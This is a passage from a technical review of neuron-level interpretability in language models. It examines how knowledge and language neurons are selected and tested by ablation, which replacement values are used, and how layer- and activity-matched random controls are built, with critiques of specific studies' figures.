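| LLaMA-2 7B (32 layers) | Irregular | 15 | 0 | 14 |

In GPT-2, most neurons for regular nouns are in the first layer, while those for irregular nouns are spread across the layers. The grammatical rule is the same in both cases, so the profile must depend on something else, perhaps the words in the prompts. In LLaMA-2, almost all the neurons for both types are at the top. The lists of neurons are too short and selective to give precise proportions, but they show that this rule is not generally located at either the top or the bottom.

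### One fact in several wordings

If a neuron belongs to a fact, it should also still appear when only the wording of the question changes. Dai and colleagues relied on this when they discarded neurons that did not recur across prompts, to remove those that responded to syntax or particular words. But the filter keeps neurons that respond to anything the prompts have in common, so it can also select grammar neurons when the prompts share a grammatical pattern.

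Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, instead selected neurons separately for each wording and measured how many recurred. They used GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B and Llama-3-8B, with three different methods for finding the neurons. If $\mathcal N_i$ is the set selected for wording $i$, their consistency score is

$$\text{CS}=\frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } \mathcal N_i}{\text{number of neurons in at least one } \mathcal N_i}$$

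Suppose three wordings select neurons {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 7, 8, 9}. Nine different neurons appear, and two of them, 1 and 2, are selected by more than one wording, so the score is 0.22. The measure is lenient because neuron 2 counts even though the third wording does not select it.

With a fixed threshold on the score, all three methods classified 77% of the facts in Llama-3-8B as inconsistent, compared with 55% in LLaMA-2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, so the scores are more informative. In Llama-3-8B, the inconsistent facts averaged 0.03, and even the consistent ones averaged only 0.16 to 0.19.

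Chen and colleagues then set the weights of the neurons selected for one wording to zero, and scored how well this erasure carried over to other wordings. In Llama-3-8B the score was 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Erasing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40, but it also roughly doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Low consistency therefore predicts where an intervention fails to generalise, which suggests it is not just noise in the selection.

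This rules out a small, fixed set of neurons for most facts, at least as these methods identify them. It also complicates the defence of knowledge neurons, because if two wordings of the same fact select largely different neurons, finding different neurons for facts and grammar does not by itself show that the neurons have different functions. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the overlap between the neurons selected by two halves of the prompts for a single fact.

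Rewording a fact might change which neurons a method selects without changing their distribution across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods for finding language-specific neurons selected mostly different neurons, but with a similar distribution across layers. If rewording has the same effect, a stable layer profile would reflect where the method tends to find neurons for any question, not where the model stores a particular fact.

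### The same language in another script

French and Japanese differ in script, vocabulary and grammar, so a neuron that separates them could be responding to any of these. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* tries to isolate the effect of script by automatically converting translated sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Korean into Latin letters, once with diacritics and once without. It then runs LAPE separately on the original and romanised texts and compares the selected neurons. Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B.

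The neurons appear to depend on a language's written form. The overlap between the neurons for the original script and those for the romanised text was typically below 0.3 on the Jaccard measure (shared neurons divided by neurons in either set). The romanised texts had almost no neurons in common with English, so the model was not simply processing them as English. The overlap between scripts was also low in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which could translate romanised text fairly well, so it is unlikely that the neurons changed only because the models handled the input poorly.

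The paper describes the sets as nearly disjoint, which is too strong for the upper end of this range. Two sets of 100 neurons with a Jaccard score of 0.3 share about 46 neurons. The description is fair for values well below 0.3.

The second run also romanises every language that has a non-Latin script, and LAPE scores each neuron relative to all the languages in the run. A neuron could therefore respond to Hindi exactly as before but lose its label because it now also fires on romanised Bengali. Romanising only one language per run would separate a change in the neuron's response to that language from a change in its responses to the others.

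In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the neurons for the two scripts is low in the early layers, rises to about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, and then declines. Overlap also rises in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Low overlap is expected in the first layers because the two scripts use different tokens, but the separation continues well beyond them. These figures do not show whether romanised text would give a different layer profile, since each layer could have the same number of neurons for both scripts even if the neurons themselves differ.

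The finding is evidence against treating the selected neurons as detectors of an abstract language. It does not rule out that the bottom layers convert text into a shared representation. A neuron that helps to convert Hindi words in their usual script would have to respond to that script, and a different neuron could do the same for the romanised spelling. Some neurons do seem to reflect more than spelling, because those selected for both scripts contained more information about a language's family, grammar and sound system than those selected for only one.

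In the second experiment, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, leaving the tokens largely intact, and selected the neurons again. This time the overlap was moderate to high, often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, which suggests that most of the neurons do not depend on normal word order. The result also provides a check on the romanisation result, because it shows that LAPE can recover many of the same neurons from altered text.

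The highest overlaps may be partly an artifact of the shuffling. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not normally put spaces between words, so if the shuffling split sentences at spaces, it would have left text in these languages almost unchanged. This can't explain the whole result, since overlap was also high for Korean and for languages in Cyrillic script, which use spaces. In every language, shuffling preserves both the vocabulary and the script, so we can't tell from this test which of the two the neurons respond to.

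Wilam's code experiments offer a similar comparison on a smaller scale. OpenCoder uses one token for an indented `for` and another for a `for` at the start of a line, and the two tokens' vectors are as unrelated as those of a random pair. Yet the neurons selected for loops with the two tokens overlap by 49% (Jaccard 0.33), compared with about 84% for repeated draws of the same token. When the same token is used in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) instead of a loop, the overlap is only 25% to 27%. Wilam's method subtracts part of the response to the token, which LAPE does not, so function should play a greater role in his results. The overlap between the two loop tokens increased from the first checkpoint to the last.

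## What removing the neurons tests

A neuron could respond only to French and still contribute nothing to how a model handles French. Ablating (removing) the neurons identified as French tests whether the model uses them. Repeating the test for several languages also shows whether removing a language's neurons harms only that language.

### The damage matrix

The standard check has four steps:

1. Select a set of neurons for each language.
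2. Replace the activations of one set, for example with zero, and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Measure how much worse the model predicts text in every language, not only the one on the label.
4. Repeat this for each set and arrange the results in a grid, with one row per set and one column per language of text.

The usual measure is the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If $L_k$ is the loss on text in language $k$, the entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is

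$$D_{ik}=L_k(\text{set } i \text{ replaced})-L_k(\text{intact model})$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so an entry of 0.69 means perplexity doubled. The grid's diagonal shows on-target damage, such as the damage to French from replacing French neurons, and all other entries show off-target damage.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* condenses the grid into a selectivity score. For $K$ languages with one set each, it is

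$$\text{Sel}=\frac{\sum_i D_{ii}}{\sum_i \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq i}D_{ik}}$$

A score of 1 means that replacing a set harms its own language no more than it harms the average other language.

The selectivity score, which is the ratio of on-target to off-target damage, can hide how large the damage is. In SmolLM3-3B, 749 neurons are on both the LAPE list and the list from the paper's own method, which measures how much a neuron's responses to different languages overlap. Their selectivity is 239. Another 1,505 neurons are only on the overlap method's list. Their selectivity is lower, at 204, but removing them causes more than twice as much on-target damage (0.707 compared with 0.331). Off-target damage is at most 0.003 for both groups, so tiny changes in it change the score a lot. Studies should therefore report both kinds of damage along with the score.

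### Removing language neurons from LLaMA-2 70B

Tang and colleagues set the neurons for each language to zero and measured perplexity on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. In LLaMA-2 7B, the large increases were mainly in the language whose neurons were removed. The effects were less confined to that language when they selected neurons by the entropy of their average activations instead of their activation probabilities. For example, removing the Indonesian neurons chosen this way also made the model worse at Spanish.

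For LLaMA-2 70B, they also asked the model open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French | Vietnamese | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 2.86 | 3.51 | 4.19 | 3.70 | 4.16 |
| Random | 4.18 | 2.99 | 3.35 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 4.42 |
| Chinese | **2.46** | 2.31 | 2.96 | 3.56 | 3.64 | 3.56 |
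| Japanese | 3.21 | **1.84** | 3.07 | 3.69 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | **2.01** | 2.57 | 3.14 | 3.34 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.29 | **2.50** | 3.01 | 3.59 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.49 | 3.19 | **2.74** | 3.59 |
| Indonesian | 3.67 | 2.80 | 2.67 | 3.10 | 3.21 | **2.84** |

Removing the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score from 4.30 to 2.46, while removing random neurons lowers it only to 4.18. In every column, the lowest score is on the diagonal. This is good evidence that each set matters for its own language, but it doesn't show that the sets are strictly necessary, because the scores stay well above the minimum of 1.

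The evidence for specificity is weaker. Removing the French neurons lowers the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29, close to the 2.01 reached by removing the Spanish neurons. For three of the six languages, removing that language's neurons lowers another language's score more than its own. Removing the Spanish neurons lowers the French score by 1.62 points and the Spanish score by 1.50. Removing the Japanese neurons lowers the Chinese score slightly more than the Japanese score, and removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers both the Spanish and French scores slightly more than the Vietnamese score.

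Part of this comes from the scale, since a language that starts with a low score can't drop as far. If we measure each drop as a share of the distance from the starting score to the minimum, removing the Spanish neurons lowers Spanish by 60% and French by 51%, and removing the Japanese neurons also lowers Japanese the most. Removing the Vietnamese neurons still lowers Spanish (41%) more than Vietnamese (36%).

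On-target damage averages 1.39 points across the table and off-target damage averages 0.63, a selectivity of 2.2. This ratio is not comparable with scores based on loss, because GPT-4's ratings use a different scale. Removing random neurons changed the six scores by almost nothing on average, with individual changes between −0.17 and +0.26. The off-target damage is too large to be the usual effect of removing neurons, so the sets have some effect on languages other than the one on their label.

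Removing one language's neurons can damage the model's performance in another language partly because the sets overlap. Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese belong to both languages, so removing either set also removes part of the other. Neurons assigned only to French could also help the model with Spanish. Removing only neurons with a single label would show how much of the damage comes from overlap.

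In one example from Tang and colleagues, removing a model's Chinese neurons disrupted the form of its answer more than the content. Asked in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Everest, the model replied in traditional characters mixed with English phrases, but it still described a climber at the summit.

### What to put in a neuron's place

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, note that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, with no particular claim to be neutral. They describe several alternatives:

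- **Zero** removes what a neuron writes to the residual stream.
- **The mean** replaces the activation with its average over some reference inputs. For a French neuron, the average over other languages simulates how the neuron would behave if the text were not French.
- **Resampling** uses the neuron's value on a different input. The value is realistic, but it can bring in misleading information from that input.
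- **The optimal constant** is the fixed value that leaves the model's loss as low as possible. On the inputs used to choose it, this value cannot do more damage than zero or the mean, so it isolates the cost of preventing the activation from varying.

Setting neurons to zero changes some much more than others. If a neuron's activation averages 3 in every language with a standard deviation of 0.5, setting it to zero moves it six standard deviations from its average. That could disrupt every language, even if the neuron's normal variation has no effect on the output. Another neuron might already be close to zero on the target language, so setting it to zero tests very little.

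The next table shows both replacements in Llama-3.1-8B for neurons chosen by the overlap method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification*. Distance is the number of standard deviations between a neuron's average on its own language and the replacement value. Damage is the on-target increase in loss on Wikipedia text.

| Language | Distance to zero | Distance to other languages' mean | Damage with zero | Damage with mean |
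|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| Chinese | 1.76 | 1.85 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| French | 2.03 | 2.12 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 1.98 | 2.05 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 1.79 | 1.91 | 0.881 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1.94 | 2.04 | 0.419 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 2.00 | 2.17 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

The English neurons are usually near zero on English text, so setting them to zero barely changes their values and does almost no damage. Setting them to the mean changes their values three times as much and does over a hundred times as much damage.

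But replacing these neurons' activations with their mean also raises them on English text, because they are usually higher on other languages. The damage shows that the model's performance on English depends on these activations staying low, which is different from depending on what the neurons write.

The paper's statement that the two replacements have relatively similar effects in languages other than English fits Indonesian, but not French, where damage rises fourfold, or Spanish, where it rises elevenfold. The distances cannot explain these increases. The Spanish neurons average −0.01 on other languages, so replacing a typical neuron's value with the mean is almost the same as replacing it with zero. A few unusual neurons may be responsible. About 2% of the Spanish set, or 12 neurons, have a negative average on Spanish text, and the mean used to replace them could be far from zero. Replacing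 these neurons separately would test this explanation.

The damage for Chinese is tiny because the overlap method puts most Chinese neurons in groups with other languages, mainly Japanese. Replacing the 232 neurons in the joint Chinese and Japanese set raises the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. A weak diagonal entry can therefore mean that the method has put a language's neurons under another label.

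### The selector and the replacement work together

A comparison of two methods for selecting neurons can depend on the value that replaces the neurons' activations. The table below shows the on-target damage from the same paper, averaged over seven languages.

| Model | Selection method | Neurons | Damage with zero | Damage with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 4,587 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
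| Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap | 2,972 | 0.37 | 1.20 |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 3,962 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Overlap | 2,254 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | LAPE | 3,502 | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | Overlap | 3,058 | 1.43 | 1.85 |

Replacing activations with the mean does about twice as much damage for the overlap method's neurons as for LAPE's in the first two models. Replacing them with zero does almost the same damage for both methods, and slightly more for LAPE's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B, the difference is small with either replacement.

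The paper's main result is measured per neuron to account for the size of the sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the overlap method's neurons causes 4.9 times as much on-target damage per neuron as removing LAPE's on Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on a second corpus. Both figures use the mean as the replacement value. Using zero instead roughly halves the Wikipedia figure, to 2.4.

This does not make the mean a biased choice, because setting LAPE's neurons to the mean also does more damage than setting them to zero. But the overlap method looks for neurons whose values differ between languages, and the mean swaps one language's typical value for another's, so the intervention disturbs the same property that the method selects for. Equally large shifts in random neurons caused only about 1% of the damage, which shows that the selected neurons do matter. However, the claim that the overlap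 method finds more important neurons depends on both the selector and the replacement. Studies that compare selectors should test every selector with every replacement.

A large increase in loss also does not always mean a large drop in ability. The average increase of 1.20 in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies perplexity by 3.3. The same intervention lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 points, from an average of 47.0%, on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test where guessing would give 25%. The model therefore kept almost four-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Choosing an answer does not require writing in the language, so these neurons may matter more for predicting text in a language than for understanding it.

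Li and Subramani found that their main conclusions did not depend on the replacement. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they scored neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They call the neurons kept in at least half of a task's examples its circuit. They then compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit and when they removed other tasks' circuits.

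With a scoring method called EAP-IG, removing a task's own set of neurons lowered its performance by 29.4 percentage points more than removing other tasks' sets when zero replaced the neurons' activations, and by 36.1 points more when the mean replaced them. With a second method, RelP, the gaps were 26.8 and 30.7 points. Individual results changed more between the two replacements. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG gap rose from 19.9 points with zero to 32.2 with the mean.

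Their result may be steadier because they compared sets from the same selector, so any bias in the replacement affects both sides of the comparison. They also replaced the product inside each gated neuron instead of the gate output. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, this product is positive about half the time, which puts zero near the middle of its usual values. If the same holds in their models, zero is a less unusual replacement for the product than for many gate outputs.

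Tanwar and Atanasova tried both zero and the mean as replacements in their reward models, and chose zero because the effects of using the mean varied much more between models. Less variation makes results easier to compare, but it does not show that zero is the better test. A replacement far outside a neuron's normal range could cause consistent damage that has little to do with what the neuron usually does.

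### When removal appears harmless

A small drop in performance does not prove that the removed neurons were unimportant. In one of Li and Subramani's tasks, the model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and it has to name the recipient. Removing the neurons shared by most examples did not change accuracy.

A follow-up on Gemma-2-2B suggests why. Li and Subramani removed learned features of the residual stream instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 100%. Removing the features that mattered most for each individual example lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which means the probability itself fell by a factor of more than 100,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ between examples. Accuracy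 also would not reveal a drop in the correct name's probability if that name still ranked first.

For most tasks, the neurons that recur in at least half of the examples make up only about 4% of the important neurons in any one example. A fixed list of French neurons could likewise leave out many neurons that matter for particular French sentences.

Redundancy can also hide a neuron's importance. If either of two neurons is enough to push the model towards French words, removing one does nothing, but removing both does a lot of damage. Results in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* fit this pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the 989 neurons that LAPE and the overlap method both identify causes on-target damage of 0.265, and replacing the other 1,983 neurons on the overlap list causes 0.295. Replacing all 2,972 together causes 1.198, more than twice the sum of the two. Replacing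 the full overlap list also causes more damage than the sum of its parts in SmolLM3-3B (1.395 compared with 1.038), as does replacing the full LAPE list in both models.

This could mean that the remaining neurons partly compensate for the ones removed. It could also happen without redundancy if loss rises slowly after a small disturbance and faster after a large one. In either case, testing only part of a set understates the whole set's effect, and "damage per neuron" depends on how many neurons the researchers replace at once. Both problems complicate ablating one band of layers at a time.

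Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. A neuron in layer 20, for example, can respond more strongly when the signal from layer 2 is missing. The rescaling step before each block can produce a similar effect without any neuron responding differently. Suppose two components write to the stream at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4. Their sum has length 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the larger contribution has length 0.8. If researchers remove the smaller one, the larger one has length 1 after rescaling, which is 25% stronger. If this contribution also favours French, it makes up for part of the loss.

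To detect compensation, researchers can repeat the ablation while holding all later components at their original activations. If the damage is then larger, the later layers were compensating. Neurons in the bottom layers have many layers above them that could compensate, while neurons in the last layer have none, so equal damage from ablating the two ends would not imply equal contributions. Ablation can also overstate the contribution of bottom-layer neurons, because an error near the input can grow as it passes through later layers.

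### When damage is too general

Removing a set of neurons can do far more damage than removing random ones even if the set has no special connection with the task. Li and Subramani also built sets from whole attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. When they scored components with EAP-IG and replaced the removed ones with zero, the drop in accuracy from removing a task's set exceeded the drop from removing a random set of the same size and mix of components by an average of 56% of the model's original accuracy. But removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' sets did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the sets for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks, half of the model's total. Testing only one task would have made these shared components look like that task's mechanism.

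General damage can even look specific when a model starts below chance. Tanwar and Atanasova trained one reward model to prefer harmless answers and another to prefer helpful ones, then removed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation from each. The table shows accuracy on pairs of answers to questions that a chatbot should either refuse or respond to. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct behaviour | Before removal | After removal |
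|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Refuse | 98.7% | 71.2% |
| Harmless | Respond | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpful | Refuse | 11.5% | 27.5% |
| Helpful | Respond | 91.4% | 70.1% |

Tanwar and Atanasova take the mirrored changes as evidence that the neurons support one objective and suppress the other. But all four results move towards 50%, as they would if removal simply made the models' choices more random. The scores also moved closer to zero after the removal, which fits this simpler explanation. Removing random neurons did less harm, so the selected neurons do matter, but the rise in accuracy on the opposite type of question does not show that they were suppressing anything.

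In a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, removing the neurons that ranked highly for both objectives lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons specific to either objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The reported overlap between the two lists of top-ranked neurons implies that the shared set was about twice as large as each of the others, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy loss. Neurons that are highly active whatever the input would appear on both lists, and setting them to zero could disrupt almost any task.

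### Removing only part of a neuron's range

A neuron may serve several concepts, with a different range of activations for each. Replacing its activation everywhere then damages all of them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues studied this in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), using BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B and concepts such as the topic of a news story. Their "neurons" are components of the hidden state that each layer passes on, not feed-forward neurons. Many of the units most active for one concept were also among the most active for others. In GPT-2, for example, the top 30% of units for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%.

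Haider and colleagues found that a unit's activations for one concept roughly follow a bell curve, often with little overlap between concepts. They therefore intervene only when an activation $a$ falls within a range around the concept's average $\mu_c$:

$$a'=\begin{cases} r & \text{if } \mu_c-\tau\sigma_c\le a\le\mu_c+\tau\sigma_c\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation for that concept, $r$ is the replacement value and $\tau$ sets the width of the range.

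Applied to the earlier invented neuron that averages 3 on French text and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the rule has these effects:

| $\tau$ | Range replaced | French activations replaced | Other activations replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 95% | 2% |
| 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 | 99.7% | 16% |

In tests that tried to erase one concept, replacing activations only within that concept's range reduced the harm to other concepts by up to 25 percentage points compared with replacing the units everywhere, and by up to 14 points on Llama. The restricted intervention changes fewer activations, so it should do somewhat less harm. The comparison is most informative when both interventions suppress the target concept equally well. In GPT-2, the ranges for different concepts overlap heavily in the early layers and start to separate around layers 5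 and 6, so the method is less able to target a single concept near the input.

Range-restricted ablation causes less collateral damage than ordinary ablation, which is a clear advantage for editing a model, but it is a weaker test of whether a neuron is specific to French. In the table, a range with $\tau = 2$ leaves 98% of the activations on other languages unchanged, so damage to those languages would be small even if the neuron were essential to them.

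## Which random neurons make a fair comparison

Removing a few thousand neurons can damage a model whichever neurons they are. To show that a labelled set matters more than a random one, researchers also remove random neurons and compare the results. Wilam compares the neurons for each Python construct with random sets of the same size. A random set drawn uniformly from a model with equally wide layers has about a quarter of its neurons in each quarter of the stack. LAPE's set for Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, has 67% of its neurons in the last quarter and only 5% in the first.

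This mismatch matters if ordinary neurons do more damage at some depths than at others, where damage is the increase in loss. In the invented example below, one end of a model is eight times as fragile as the rest, and we assume that damage adds up across neurons.

| | Fragile bottom | Fragile top |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per 1,000 neurons in the bottom quarter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Damage per 1,000 neurons in either middle quarter | 0.01 | 0.01 |
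| Damage per 1,000 neurons in the top quarter | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 random neurons, spread evenly | 0.110 | 0.110 |
| 4,000 random neurons, spread like LAPE's set | 0.054 | 0.228 |

Suppose the top layers are fragile and a set of French neurons with LAPE's profile does 0.20 damage. The set looks important compared with the evenly spread control (0.110), but it does less damage than random neurons from its own layers (0.228). If the bottom layers are fragile instead, a set that did 0.10 damage would seem no better than chance, even though it did almost twice as much damage as random neurons from the same layers.

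### Damage depends on depth

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the early and final layers did the most harm, while the middle layers tolerated both kinds of change. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Lad and colleagues suggest that this layer extends the initial token vectors, so the rest of the network can't process the current token properly without it.

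The random-layer control in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. The study used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model in which 6 of the 24 layers use ordinary attention and the other 18 use a substitute that needs less computation. Removing the six attention layers raised perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average over five trials. The paper presents this 66-fold difference as a sign that losing the attention layers does less damage than losing arbitrary layers, though it warns that the random results vary widely.

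Nearly all of the random sets' average perplexity comes from one trial, which removed the first layer and reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350. The first layer is not an attention layer, so the tested set could not have included it. Removing the attention layers did more damage than the other four random removals, which also left the first layer in place. Four trials are too few to establish this reversal, but they do show that the original comparison depends on one layer.

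Which end of a model is more fragile also depends on what a study measures. Borobia and colleagues divided Falcon-H1-0.5B, a second hybrid model, into thirds. They then removed its state-space components, which do a job similar to attention, from one third at a time.

| Components removed from | General-knowledge questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 40% |
| Early third | 25.5% | 2% |
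| Middle third | 45.4% | 28% |
| Late third | 53.8% | 16% |

The late third hardly matters for the knowledge questions, but it matters more than the middle third for maths. The maths results are rough because they come from as few as 50 problems. When the researchers instead measured how much removing a component changed the distribution of predicted tokens, two of the largest effects came from layers 30 and 33, near the top of the 36-layer stack. No single correction for depth would therefore suit every study, and researchers need to measure the damage from random neurons with the same test they use for the selected ones.

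Both studies removed either attention along with feed-forward neurons or attention-like components alone. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked at much smaller units. They added noise to a model's input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero one at a time until perplexity rose at least tenfold. In 21 models, removing as few as three units could be enough. In Gemma-7B, zeroing the top-ranked units raised perplexity from 9.98 to more than $10^{21}$.

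Qin and colleagues report that these critical units tend to lie in the outer layers, especially in the matrix that produces the feed-forward block's output. The units are evidently not neurons in the usual sense, because the paper counts over 1.1 billion in a 72-billion-parameter model, while LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million feed-forward neurons. The ranking uses raw changes in activation, which favours units with large values, so the clustering may partly reflect where those units are. The collapse does not depend on the ranking, though, and it means that a control drawn from the outer layers can be much more harmful than one drawn from the middle.

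Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, also found small sets of neurons whose removal disables a model, but these "keystone neurons" are less concentrated in particular layers. Their counts by layer form a shallow U in the Qwen2.5 models and are fairly even in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. This conflicts with Qin and colleagues' findings less than it seems to, because Ji and colleagues began by keeping the most active units within each matrix of each layer, which favours an even profile.

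Neurons at different depths also have different functions. Lad and colleagues classified feed-forward neurons by how their output vectors affect the scores of possible next tokens. "Prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of certain tokens, and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Across 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the middle layers and are most common about 85% of the way through the model, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. If the neurons being studied are mostly in the upper layers, a control set spread evenly across layers would contain too few of both types. This classification uses only the weights, so it does not measure how much damage removing these neurons would do.

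### Matching by layer

A layer-matched control contains as many neurons in each layer as the tested set, drawn at random from the layer's other neurons. Zhao and colleagues used such controls for speech models that judge whether a speaker is cognitively impaired. For each model and type of input, they selected two sets of neurons, one that fired more often for speakers the model correctly judged healthy and one that fired more often for those it correctly judged impaired. Each set contained 0.5% of the model's feed-forward neurons. This gave 24 sets from five models, each with 20 layer-matched controls.

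A set passed only if the effect of removing it stood out from the controls on both the average probability of the answer "impaired" and the log-odds of that answer against "healthy". The change also had to go in the predicted direction. For instance, removing "healthy" neurons should make the model more likely to answer "impaired". Seven of the 24 sets passed after correction for the number of tests.

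In one of the strongest cases, removing a "healthy" set from a model called Kimi-Audio reversed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers, while removing random sets reversed 16% on average. Across the four strongest cases, removing the chosen set moved the log-odds by 1.6 to 2.6, while removing matched random sets moved them by no more than 0.17 on average.

The researchers chose every neuron in the 17 failed sets because it fired at different rates for the two groups of speakers, so a selective response was not enough to give a set more influence than its neighbours. All seven successful sets came from three of the five models.

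When many neurons in a layer have language labels, a layer-matched control for the French neurons could contain many neurons specific to other languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, for example, the second layer has 6,884 language assignments among 28,672 neurons. Comparing the effects of removing each group would then test whether French depends more on French neurons than on a mixture of ordinary neurons and neurons for other languages. A study that wants ordinary neurons as its baseline should exclude all labelled neurons from the control.

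### Matching by activity

Neurons in the same layer can still differ greatly in how active they are. Setting neurons with low activity to zero barely changes their output, so zeroing a control set made up mostly of these neurons will look harmless whatever the tested neurons do.

Wilam found signs of this effect in OpenCoder-1.5B. His main selection standardises activations separately for each kind of position. He also made a second selection using a single standard for all positions, which admits neurons whose activations are large only because of where he reads them. At the end of pretraining, removing the second selection raised the loss by a median of 0.73 more than removing random neurons, compared with 0.40 for the main selection. Wilam attributes the difference to ablation having a greater effect when the removed activations are larger, so the second selection's neurons may look more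 important only because of their size.

For their eight strongest sets, Zhao and colleagues drew 20 further controls that matched the tested set in each layer on how often neurons fired and on their average gate output. Six of the eight sets passed this test, and all six had also passed the layer-matched test. The table shows the change in the log-odds of "impaired" for four of the eight.

| Model and input | Neurons removed | Tested set | Activity-matched sets, mean ± standard deviation | Passes |
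|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | Healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 | Yes |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, speech | Impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 | Yes |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, speech and transcript | Impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 | No |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | Healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 | No |

In most cases the activity-matched sets still have an average effect near zero. The test is harder to pass mainly because the effects of individual sets vary so much. Removing very active neurons can push a decision strongly either way, even if researchers did not choose them for that decision.

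The "impaired" set from Qwen3-Omni-30B had passed the layer-matched test. Its neurons shift the answer in the predicted direction, but most of the equally active sets produced a larger shift in the opposite direction. Activity matching is especially important in a mixture-of-experts model like this one because an average expert receives only 6.25% of tokens, so a layer-matched random set contains many neurons that rarely run.

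A control can also be too similar to the tested set. Zhao and colleagues selected neurons by their firing rates, and the activity-matched sets shared part of the difference between healthy and impaired speakers. In several cases this difference was at least as large as in the tested set. These controls therefore don't represent neurons unrelated to the decision. Zhao and colleagues keep the layer-matched sets as their main comparison because they want to know whether influence is concentrated in a few neurons or spread evenly. The activity-matched sets help show which property of the selected neurons gives them that influence.

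The researchers also built controls from possible confounders. Speakers with impairments tend to pause more and speak more slowly, so the controls removed neurons that respond to properties such as speech rate and recording length instead of those chosen for impairment. In Kimi-Audio, removing these neurons reproduced less than half of the original effect or moved the answers in the opposite direction. The effects were stronger in MiniCPM-o-4.5 and especially in Qwen3-Omni-30B, so the shift in these two models is not unique to neurons chosen for impairment. A study of French neurons could similarly select and remove neurons that respond to topic or formatting within French text.

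### Matching the size of the disturbance

Activity describes a neuron before the intervention. A displacement-matched control instead equates how far the intervention moves the neurons. If a study replaces the gate output $g_j$ of each neuron in a set $S$ with a value $r_j$, the immediate change in what the feed-forward block writes to the residual stream is

$$\Delta h=\sum_{j\in S}(r_j-g_j)\,u_j\,w_{\text{out},j}$$

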